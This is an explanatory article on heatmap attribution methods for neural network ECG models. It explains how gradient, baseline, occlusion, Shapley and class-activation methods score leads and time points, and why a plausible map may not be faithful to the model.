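# Saliency maps and other explanations of neural network ECG models, and their effect on clinicians' trust

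## The ECG, the neural network and the question a heatmap is meant to answer

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose abnormal rhythms, past and present heart attacks, and faults in the tissue that conducts each beat through the heart. For decades ECG machines have printed a suggested interpretation beside the tracing. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to interpret ECGs too, and to do some things no human reader can, such as estimate from the tracing how well the heart pumps. Such a network, called an AI-ECG model, takes the recording as input and outputs a diagnosis, a risk or a measurement, but no reason for it.

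Developers often try to explain a network's prediction by laying a heatmap over the ECG tracing. The colours mark the stretches of the recording that a separate calculation, called an attribution method, has scored as important to the prediction. The heatmap is easy to read, but it is much harder to tell whether it reflects what the network computed, whether it has anything to do with the heart, and whether it helps the doctor. The answers depend on what an ECG contains and what a network does with it.

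### Twelve views of one heartbeat

Each normal beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of pacemaker cells in the right atrium, and spreads as a wave of depolarisation, the change in voltage across cell membranes that triggers contraction. The atria (the two upper chambers) depolarise first, producing a small bump called the P wave. The atrioventricular (AV) node then briefly delays the impulse before it reaches the ventricles, the large lower chambers, whose depolarisation produces the tall, narrow QRS complex. Next comes the ST segment, which is normally flat, and then the T wave, as the ventricles recover, or repolarise. Two intervals also matter. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, gives its usual range as 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS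 complex to the end of the T wave, and ECG readers correct it for heart rate because it varies with rate.

A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads. A lead in this sense is not a wire but a voltage trace, the difference between two electrodes or between one electrode and an average of several. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) view the heart in a vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) view it in a horizontal one. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, a joint statement of three American cardiology bodies, set out the usual model. At any instant a single arrow, the heart vector **H**, stands in for the heart's electrical activity. Each lead has a vector **L** of its own, whose direction and length depend on the geometry of the body and the electrical resistance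 of its tissues. The voltage in the lead is the projection of one on the other, multiplied by the length of the lead vector:

V = **H** · **L** = |**H**| |**L**| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. Depolarisation moving towards a lead's positive electrode gives an upward deflection, and moving away from it a downward one. At right angles there is almost nothing to see.

A finding can be plain in one lead and absent from another. The inferior wall of the heart, which the right coronary artery usually supplies, faces leads II, III and aVF. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) give the textbook signs in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*. An old infarction of the inferior wall leaves long, deep Q waves (the initial downward part of the QRS complex) in those three leads, while an old anterior infarction shows up in V1 to V3. A heatmap therefore has to pick out a lead as well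 as a moment in the beat.

The lead is the trickier of the two. As Oporto, Mauricio and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, point out, the machine calculates aVR, aVL and aVF from leads I, II and III, and lead III is itself just lead II minus lead I. Two limb leads therefore fix the other four:

III = II − I
aVR = −(I + II)/2
aVL = I − II/2
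aVF = II − I/2

Lead aVF is therefore also the average of leads II and III. A network that uses aVF and one that uses II and III equally can compute the same output, but their heatmaps would colour different leads. Clinicians should therefore be cautious about reading anatomical meaning into the coloured lead.

### Stated criteria and learned filters

Conventional ECG software, as Kligfield and colleagues describe it, filters the signal, finds the beats and combines the typical ones into an average or median beat for each lead. It then locates the beginning and end of each wave, measures amplitudes and intervals, and classifies the result by rules or by statistics. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives a simple example of a rule: if the PR interval is longer than 200 ms, the machine reports first-degree heart block.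 Another rule uses the Sokolow-Lyon index, which is the height of the R wave in V5 plus the depth of the S wave in V1. A sum above 3.5 millivolts is a sign of a thickened left ventricle.

Software of this type makes many mistakes. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2025 study in which 39% of automatically interpreted ECGs were misread. But a reader can trace such mistakes. If the printout reports first-degree block, she can measure the PR interval herself and check whether the criterion is met or whether the software has, for example, misplaced the start of the P wave. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a 2025 scoping review, lists transparent, easily audited logic among the advantages of rule-based algorithms.

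A convolutional neural network, the most common design in the studies of ECG heatmaps, has no measurement step. It slides small filters along the recording. Leaving aside some normalisation, a first-layer filter *k* that is seven samples wide computes, at each time *t*,

$$h_k(t)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{j=-3}^{3} w_{k,\ell,j}\,x_\ell(t+j)\Big)$$

where *x*ℓ(*t*) is the voltage in lead ℓ and the *w* and *b* are adjustable numbers, the weights and the bias. The output is large where the local shape of the signal matches the pattern of the weights. A second layer applies filters to the outputs of the first, and so on upwards, until the last layer produces a single score *s* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled ECGs so that the probabilities move towards the labels. Nobody tells a filter what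 to respond to.

*Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) tests heatmaps on a typical network. It has 22 convolutional layers with filters seven samples wide, and it halves the time resolution every two layers, so that deeper filters combine information from longer stretches of the beat. Networks in the field have millions of weights or more, and Wagner and colleagues note that they are impossible to interpret weight by weight. Newer models often use transformers, which relate distant moments of a recording to one another directly, but they are no easier to interpret. A network that detects first-degree block may contain a combination of weights that in effect measures the PR interval. It may equally contain one that responds to something that only tended to accompany a long PR interval in the training data, and the output probability would look the same.

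### What goes into the network

The input for a full recording is a grid of voltages, with one row per lead and one column per sample. At 500 samples a second, a ten-second recording of twelve leads contains 12 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 voltages. An attribution method returns a second grid with one score for each voltage, and the heatmap shows these scores in colour.

Many models take less input. Wagner and colleagues used 2.5-second stretches at 100 samples a second, or 3,000 numbers in all. Arends and colleagues used the median beat, a representative heartbeat that the ECG machine computes by aligning and combining the recorded beats. They kept only eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6), which loses no information because the other four can be calculated from I and II. A median beat has less noise and makes heatmaps from different patients easier to compare.

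Reducing an ECG to a single median beat also removes information. Atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder in which the atria quiver instead of contracting, has two classic signs: the P waves are missing, and the gaps between beats vary without any pattern. The median beat does not contain those gaps. Arends and colleagues' models still separated atrial fibrillation cases from non-cases very well, with an average AUROC above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation). The models must have relied on the shape of the beat, presumably the missing P wave, though other traces of the arrhythmia may also remain after the averaging. A heatmap of such a model cannot highlight the irregular rhythm, which is the sign many clinicians would check first.

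Other models read the ECG as a picture, either a scan of a paper printout or an image drawn from the digital signal. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that the conversion may lose timing precision and introduce artefacts. Using an image also matters for explanation, because the scores are assigned to pixels, and the pixels of a scan include the paper grid and any printed text as well as the heart's signal.

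### Findings on the tracing and findings behind it

Some AI-ECG models detect findings that a cardiologist could also report, such as atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block. In left bundle branch block, a conduction fault delays activation of the left ventricle and widens the QRS complex to at least 120 ms, with a characteristic shape in V1. Heatmaps for these models can be checked against known ECG features. Sau and Ng say that one would expect the map for a left bundle branch block model to highlight the QRS complex, and anyone with training can see whether it does.

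Other models predict things that no one can confirm by looking at the tracing. Wagner and colleagues list age, sex, anaemia, diabetes, cirrhosis, and a tendency to atrial fibrillation in patients whose rhythm is normal during the recording. The best-known example is reduced ejection fraction, in which the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Sau and Ng report that a network using the ECG alone detected reduced ejection fraction with an AUROC of 0.93. Doctors can check the network's answer against an echocardiogram, but they can't judge by eye whether its heatmap is right, because there is no agreed place on the tracing where low ejection fraction should appear.

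The network may not rely on any single place in the ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, describes networks detecting subtle patterns spread over several leads, and a coloured patch represents such patterns poorly. These are also the cases where people most want an explanation. In 2018 a proof-of-concept study, *Noninvasive assessment of dofetilide plasma concentration using a deep learning (neural network)*, used a network to estimate from the ECG how much of a heart-rhythm drug was in a patient's blood. Dofetilide is known to lengthen the QT interval, so one can guess that the network relied on that. But the study states that the segments actually used "are not known", because the network learned from the whole signal. A heatmap is meant to show which segments the network used.

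### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a clinician would expect to see. It is useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. People often confuse these, usually by taking a plausible map for a faithful one, and Arends and colleagues complain that research papers tend to show only a few maps that "look right".

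A cardiologist might approve of a heatmap that colours the QRS complex for a model that detects left bundle branch block. If someone then replaces every learned weight in the network with a random number and the new map still colours the QRS complex, the colouring does not depend on what the network had learned, because the network can no longer detect anything. The method may colour the QRS complex because it is the largest deflection on the tracing. The original map was plausible but unfaithful to the model, and knowledge of cardiology alone could not have revealed this.

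Arends and colleagues found a milder version of this invented case in practice. They took a trained atrial fibrillation model and randomised its weights layer by layer. For most of their twelve attribution methods, the correlation between the new maps and the original ones fell to nearly zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, which all use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, some correlation remained even when the whole network was random. This was only one model for one diagnosis, but it suggests that part of what a viewer sees in such a map does not come from the model's training, and the viewer cannot tell which part.

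The reverse mistake is to dismiss a map because it looks wrong. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to output the height of the P wave or the T wave. Three of the four attribution methods they tried gave the most weight to the R peak, the tall spike in the middle of the QRS complex. As they note, a network might use the R peak as a landmark to locate the other waves, in which case the maps would be faithful. Inspecting the maps more closely can't show whether the networks did this or the attribution methods failed.

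A map's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness. A map may faithfully show that the T wave drove a prediction, but not whether the model used the wave's height, its shape, or the point where it ends and hence the QT interval. Arends and colleagues rank explanations from 0, a bare probability, to 5, an account like an expert's. They put heatmaps at level 1 because a heatmap gives a location without naming the feature found there. An unfaithful map could still help. Colour over the place where a P wave should be might prompt a tired doctor to look again and notice that there isn't one. But that help would come from the prompt and her own reading of the ECG. She would have learned nothing about the model, and the map would not alert her if the model were wrong.

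### What people hope to get from an explanation

Wagner and colleagues distinguish three uses of explanation, which have different requirements: side information for the clinician, auditing of a model before deployment, and scientific discovery.

At the bedside, explanations are meant to produce calibrated trust, in which the clinician relies on the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A model's published accuracy is an average over patients, whereas an explanation is supposed to help with the individual patient, for instance by showing that a prediction of atrial fibrillation rests on a burst of muscle noise. For this to work, the map has to look different when the model errs. If it highlights a clean QRS complex on every recording, it will raise confidence in wrong predictions as much as in right ones, leading to overreliance, the acceptance of a model's output when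 it is wrong. Wagner and colleagues say that only studies with cardiologists can settle whether explanations help at the bedside, and they do not address the question themselves.

An auditor wants to know what the model does across many patients, and an implausible map can be the most useful kind for this. Sau and Ng describe a review of models that detected covid-19 on chest radiographs. Heatmaps showed that many of the models used parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which is generally used for sicker patients. They think such maps are better suited to revealing that a model is focusing on the wrong thing than to providing a real explanation. Faithfulness matters even more for discovery, because plausibility is no guide to a feature that nobody has described yet. If the ejection fraction network has picked up an unknown sign of a weak heart,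 cardiologists would like to know what it is, and a map that only matched their expectations would not show them.

Sau and Ng also report an argument that networks don't need to be explained. The argument is that doctors use many treatments whose mechanism is unclear because trials support them, that doctors often cannot explain their own decisions either, and that requiring intelligible reasons might limit networks to the level of human reasoning. The ejection fraction network supports this argument. In a randomised trial with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, teams that had its output diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% under usual care, and an echocardiogram can confirm or refute each alarm regardless of what the network relied on. Sau and Ng themselves conclude that some explainability is necessary but complete understanding is unrealistic. The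 argument against requiring explanations seems strong for screening, where a second test follows before anyone changes the treatment. It is much weaker in an emergency department, where a doctor may have to act on a suspected heart attack before any second test is available, and where she cannot infer from a good average result in a trial whether the output for her patient is wrong.

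## How attribution methods score leads and time points

An attribution method divides a single number, the network's output for one diagnosis, among thousands of input voltages, giving each one a score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because there is only one known output and as many unknown scores as inputs. Each method therefore uses its own definition of importance to choose a set.

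These definitions give different pictures of the same ECG. Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, a software toolkit for explaining ECG networks, applied six methods to one atrial fibrillation model and one recording. Four highlighted the P-wave region, while integrated gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM highlighted other parts of the tracing. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) points out that when the model and the recording stay fixed, such differences can only come from the attribution rules. The methods mostly measure different things, however, so their disagreement does not support the paper's further inference that they cannot all track the model equally well.

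### A worked example with ST elevation

Elevation of the ST segment is a leading sign of an acute heart attack. Suppose that a very simple network takes the elevation *x*, in millimetres on the ECG paper (1 mm is 0.1 millivolts), and computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises linearly with *x*, from 0 when there is no elevation to 1 at 1 mm, and stays at 1 above that. The function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which uses it without reference to cardiology.

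Suppose a model outputs 1 for a patient with 2 mm of ST elevation and would output 0 if the elevation were absent. Slightly raising or lowering the elevation would not change the output, so the elevation scores 0 on a measure of sensitivity to small changes. It scores 1 on a measure of how much of the output is due to the elevation, because removing it would change the output from 1 to 0. Both scores are correct. A clinician looking at a heatmap almost certainly has the second measure in mind, but several popular methods compute the first.

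### Gradients

The oldest of these methods is the saliency map in the strict sense, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for photographs. The score of the voltage in lead ℓ at time *t* is the size of the gradient of the network's score *s* at that voltage:

$$a_\ell(t)=\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_\ell(t)}\right|$$

The software runs the ECG forward through the network, then applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, to get the gradients for all the voltages in one backward pass. A high score means that a tiny change in that voltage would change *s* a lot. The score is 0 at 2 mm of ST elevation.

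Part of this saturation is avoidable. The last step of the network converts *s* to a probability *p*, and the slope of that conversion is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. The gradient of *p* is therefore tiny everywhere on an ECG when *p* is close to 0 or 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend explaining *s* instead. Explaining *s* does not fix saturation in earlier layers, such as that in the ST example.

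Gradients are also noisy, because they can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the input *n* times and averaging the resulting maps:

$$\bar a_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}a_i(x+\varepsilon_m),\qquad \varepsilon_m\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The score then measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the ECG, and the user sets the size of that neighbourhood by choosing σ. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the customary σ as 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values. This convention comes from photographs and suits ECGs badly. If a recording spans 20 mm from its deepest S wave to its tallest R wave, σ will be 2 to 4 mm, which is enough to obscure most P waves. In the ST example, noise with a σ of 2 mm pushes the elevation below 1 mm in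 31% of the copies, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0.31. With smaller QRS complexes, σ would be smaller and the score would fall towards 0, even though the function does not involve the QRS complex. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies also fall outside the range of valid inputs, which leaves noise in the map that averaging does not remove.

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the voltage itself:

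$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, where *s* is a weighted sum of the inputs, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly what each input adds to the total. For an ECG network, the multiplication favours tall deflections. Suppose the gradient is 0.1 per millimetre both at an R peak of 15 mm and at the top of a P wave of 1.5 mm. The R peak scores 1.5 and the P wave 0.15, although the network is equally sensitive to both. The R peak does contribute ten times as much as the P wave when both are compared with a flat line, but cardiologists rarely want to know this, because almost every patient has a tall QRS complex.

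Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives a score of zero to any point at zero voltage, whatever its gradient. In atrial fibrillation, the missing P wave leaves part of the tracing nearly flat. A network may rely on that flatness, but gradient × input will leave that part almost uncoloured. The method does not help with saturation either, because the gradient at 2 mm of ST elevation is zero and the score is therefore 2 × 0 = 0.

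Shrikumar and colleagues describe another fault, which arises at thresholds. For example, a unit might respond only to the part of an R wave above 10 mm, so that its output is max(0, x − 10). An R wave of 9.9 mm scores 0. An R wave of 10.1 mm raises the output by only 0.1 but scores 10.1, because the balancing −10 goes to the unit's bias, which does not appear on the heatmap. As a result, two patients with nearly the same ECG can get very different heatmaps.

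Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how gradients pass backward through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which apply max(0, ·) after each layer in most networks. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient that reaches a ReLU on the way back. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), an input then appears on the map only if a path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output. This makes the map cleaner but removes evidence against the diagnosis, such as a clear P wave in a model that detects atrial fibrillation.

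Guided backpropagation can also remove evidence in favour. In the ST example, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the elevation in mm. The gradient passed back to the ReLU is −1, and the method discards it because it is negative. The elevation therefore scores 0 even at 0.5 mm, where the ordinary gradient is 1. A network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) gives the same output for any elevation of zero or more, but guided backpropagation then scores the elevation 1 at both 0.5 mm and 2 mm. The score depends on how the network arranges its arithmetic, which is no use to a clinician.

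### Comparison with a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve the saturation problem. The user chooses a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of signal, and the score of input *i* is

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the software creates a series of recordings that change gradually from the baseline into the patient's ECG, computes the gradients for each, averages them, and multiplies the average by the difference between the ECG and the baseline. For 2 mm of ST elevation and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the score is 1.

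Calculated exactly, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the ECG and its output for the baseline. The developers call this property completeness and use it to check the calculation. With 20 to 300 steps, the total is usually within 5% of that difference. If it is further off, more steps are needed. This check can detect numerical errors, but not whether the right points received high scores.

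One weakness is that the path can include abnormal-looking ECGs. With a flat line as the baseline, the intermediate recordings are the patient's own ECG shrunk to 10%, 20%, 30% of its height and so on. Very low voltage is itself an abnormal finding, which doctors associate with fluid around the heart, among other causes. The network's responses to these shrunken ECGs go into the map even when the patient's voltages are normal. The maps can also be noisy. Wang and colleagues describe work showing that gradients from the saturated part of the path, where the output hardly changes, can still add a good deal to the scores.

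Another weakness appears when the network combines leads. The usual criteria for a heart attack require ST elevation in two neighbouring leads, and a network could imitate this by using the smaller of the two elevations, min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, work through this function with values of 1 and 3. Their method gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because changing the larger input doesn't affect the output at any point along the path. On an ECG, the map would colour the lead with 1 mm of elevation and leave the lead with 3 mm blank. The calculation is correct, but a cardiologist would find the map baffling. An alternative rule, described below, gives each lead half the credit. The developers call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

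DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the ECG with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It runs both inputs forward and records how much each unit's input and output differ between them. The ratio of the two differences, called a multiplier, then takes the place of the gradient in the chain rule:

m = Δoutput / Δinput

When the ST elevation goes from 0 to 2 mm, 1 − x falls by 2 and max(0, 1 − x) falls by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in the function cancel, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT's scores add up in the same way as those of integrated gradients. In the two-lead example, DeepLIFT's basic rule also gives all the credit to the smaller elevation. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and divides the credit equally.

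Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division down to the input. In its simplest form, a unit *j* with activation *a*ⱼ receives

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where *k* runs over the units in the layer above and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that uses a baseline to avoid the saturation problem. Shrikumar and colleagues report, however, that apart from adjustments for numerical stability the original rules amount to gradient × input, up to a scaling factor. By those rules the 2 mm of elevation scores 0. There are many later variants of LRP, and a paper that names only "LRP" has not told its readers which quantity it computed.

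Like guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and LRP can give the same inputs different scores in two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair. For inputs of 3 and 1, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and the Shapley-based method SHAP also avoid this fault.

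### What counts as neutral on an ECG

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues say that a baseline should contain no signal and produce an output near zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. No ECG meets all these requirements.

The usual baseline is zero voltage. On a real monitor, a flat line means that the heart has stopped or an electrode has come off, and the training data may contain few examples of either. The network's output for a flat line could therefore be anything, and one has to check that it is near zero. A model for atrial fibrillation might give a flat line a high probability because it has no P waves. Like gradient × input, a zero baseline also gives no attribution to missing waves, because the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero wherever the tracing is flat.

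Preprocessing can change which voltage zero represents. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) rescaled each recording to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as is common. Zero then represents the recording's average voltage. If the main deflections point upwards, the flat stretches between beats lie slightly below zero and get small scores that come from the rescaling rather than from the heart.

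An average beat from healthy people is a more clinically relevant baseline, because the scores then reflect how the patient differs from normal. A missing P wave can get a score because the average beat includes a P wave. Many healthy people have slight ST elevation in leads V2 and V3. If the average beat has 0.5 mm of elevation there, integrated gradients gives the patient's 2 mm a score of f(2) − f(0.5) = 0.5, compared with 1 for a flat baseline.

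This baseline works only if its waves line up with the patient's. In a ten-second recording, the patient's beats and the baseline's fall at different times, so the map would show the network's response to removing one set of QRS complexes and inserting another. Median beats avoid most of this problem because the software aligns them on the QRS complex. But the T wave comes earlier at faster heart rates, so a patient with a fast pulse and a normal T wave can still differ from the average beat both where her T wave is and where the baseline's is.

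Random noise is another possible baseline. It contains no heartbeat, and for photographs, an image of pure noise meets the requirement that the baseline contain no signal. But a single sample of noise leaves its own random pattern in the saliency map, and the network may have learned to treat noisy recordings in a particular way.

One can also draw many real ECGs as baselines and average the results, a method called expected gradients. The SHAP software library offers it as GradientSHAP. For *k* randomly chosen baselines,

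$$a_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(x_i-x_i'^{(j)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'^{(j)}+\alpha_j(x-x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where each α is a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the need to defend a single baseline, but someone still has to choose the group of patients. If half of them have no ST elevation and half have 0.5 mm, the patient's score is 0.75, give or take sampling error. So 1, 0.5 and 0.75 are all correct scores for the same 2 mm of elevation and the same model, each for a different comparison. A reader who does not know the baseline can't interpret the map.

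### Removing parts of the recording

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to photographs, needs no gradients. The user covers part of the input, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

a(S) = f(x) − f(x with segment S replaced)

Setting the ST elevation to 0 lowers the model's output from 1 to 0, so the score is 1. It is easy to explain to a clinician what this score measures, but covering a ten-second, twelve-lead recording in 50 ms windows takes 2,400 runs of the model.

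The user also has to choose what to put in the gap. Replacing a QRS complex with zeros can leave abrupt steps at the edges, and the network may react to those steps. In a related test, Suh and colleagues replaced each short window with its own mean, which erases fine detail but keeps the general shape of the tracing. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the output fell because important information was gone or because the altered input was strange, and this problem remains whatever fills the gap.

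Occlusion also fails when two parts of the ECG carry the same information. Suppose a network outputs the sum of the ST elevations in two leads, in millimetres, capped at 1, and a patient has 1 mm in each. Covering either lead leaves the output at 1, so both leads score 0, although covering both would reduce the output to 0. This is likely to be common among the limb leads, because the machine calculates four of the six from the other two.

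LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many parts at once. The user divides the ECG into segments, and the software creates hundreds or thousands of copies with random segments switched off and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, choosing *b* and the weights *w*ⱼ to minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big[f(x_z)-b-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big]^2$$

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if segment *j* is present in a copy and 0 if it is absent, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights *w*ⱼ become the heatmap. They describe the simple sum that best imitates the network near this ECG.

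LIME's result depends on how the ECG is divided into segments, which values replace them, and which altered copies count as "near" the original. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the copies may all fall in the flat part of the function, where the output doesn't change. If the copies vary the patient's ST elevation between 1.5 and 2.5 mm, LIME gives it a weight of 0, but if they remove it, the weight is 1. Because LIME generates the copies at random, two runs can produce different maps.

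Some researchers combine methods in the hope of a steadier result. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes a study that merged LIME and integrated gradients into a single map for arrhythmia models. Such a map may well look steadier, but it averages two different quantities, so a given colour on it is hard to interpret.

### Shapley values

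Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it. Here the gain is the network's output and the contributors are parts of the ECG. The parts join one after another, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order. For *n* parts,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

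where *N* is the set of all the parts and *S* is the set that joined before part *i*.

Averaging over both orders in which the leads can be added solves the redundancy problem. In the example where two leads each have 1 mm of elevation and the total saturates at 1 mm, the first lead added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. In the example where the output is the smaller of the two elevations, only the second lead added raises the output, and each lead again gets 0.5.

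An exact calculation requires the output for every combination of parts, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n parts. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) used single heartbeats of 216 samples, which have about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Treating each of the twelve leads as one part leaves only 4,096 combinations, which is feasible but gives no information about time.

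KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but weights each combination by how many parts are present instead of by its resemblance to the original. For *k* parts present out of *M*, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight as proportional to

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

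With twelve leads, a combination of one or eleven leads gets about 250 times the weight of a combination of six. The one-lead and eleven-lead combinations show the effect of a single lead most directly, either alone or when added to the other eleven.

KernelSHAP usually fills in an "absent" part with values from other recordings, as if the parts varied independently, but the parts of an ECG are related. Voltages two milliseconds apart are nearly equal, so a copy that takes every other sample from another patient is a jagged line that no heart could produce. Replacing lead III but keeping leads I and II breaks the rule that III = II − I. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unnatural combinations would cause artefacts. In the one beat that Beck and John show for all their methods, the KernelSHAP map and another based on shuffling have abrupt jumps, while the maps based on gradients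 and DeepLIFT are smoother. The jumps fit that suspicion, but sampling too few combinations would also cause them, and a smooth map is not necessarily faithful. In Suh and colleagues' comparison, KernelSHAP and LIME did poorly on ECGs despite doing reasonably well on photographs.

The SHAP library also includes DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT, and GradientSHAP. The shared name is misleading because these explainers can score the same leads differently. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of the elevations in two leads, 1 mm and 3 mm, and the baseline is zero, KernelSHAP gives each lead 0.5. GradientSHAP, like integrated gradients, gives 1 to the lead with 1 mm and 0 to the other. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for an ECG should therefore name the explainer used.

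### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) developed for photographs, scores positions inside the network instead of input voltages. The last convolutional layer has a number of channels, each of which responds to a learned pattern. Let *A*ₖ(u) be the response of channel *k* at position *u*, with *T*′ positions in all. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the positions to get a weight for each channel, and then adds up the weighted responses:

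$$\omega_k=\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{u=1}^{T'}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(u)},\qquad G(u)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\omega_k A_k(u)\Big)$$

The software stretches *G* to the length of the ECG, and the resulting map shows roughly where the network found patterns that supported the diagnosis. The outer max(0, ·) removes evidence against the diagnosis. Because the weights are gradients, saturation in the layers after the last convolution can still reduce them to zero. Averaging the gradients can also produce a zero weight. If a channel supports the diagnosis when it responds near the P wave but counts against it when it responds near the T wave, the two gradients may cancel and the channel disappears from the map.

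Grad-CAM is coarse in time because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the ECG has samples. Beck and John did not apply Grad-CAM to their network, but the layer sizes they published are enough to work out how coarse a map would be. A heartbeat of 216 samples lasts 600 ms, and the last convolutional layer has 33 positions. Tracing the filter widths back to the input shows that each position depends on 87 consecutive samples, or about 240 ms. That is long enough to contain a P wave and the whole QRS complex that follows it, so colour at that position could be due to either.

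The stretching adds its own error in this network because the network does not pad the ends of the signal. The 33 positions are centred on samples 44 to 172, so software that spreads them over all 216 samples would draw a response centred on the R peak about 60 ms too early, before the QRS complex has begun in most people. Networks that pad their inputs avoid this shift but are often coarser. A standard residual network, a popular design, shortens its input 32-fold, so at 500 samples a second neighbouring positions are 64 ms apart.

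An earlier layer would give a finer map, but its channels respond to simpler patterns that are less informative about the diagnosis. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls the last convolutional layer the conventional compromise. Users of Jang and Jo's toolkit must specify the layer, so two people can get different Grad-CAM maps from the same model.

With Grad-CAM, leads are harder to score than time points. First-layer filters usually mix all the leads, so no later channel belongs to any one lead. Grad-CAM therefore produces a single row of scores over time, which the software can only repeat across the twelve tracings. A reader may think a high score means that the network found something at that moment in every lead. Finer filters don't solve this problem. Grad-CAM can produce a separate row for each lead only if the network keeps the leads apart until a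 late layer.

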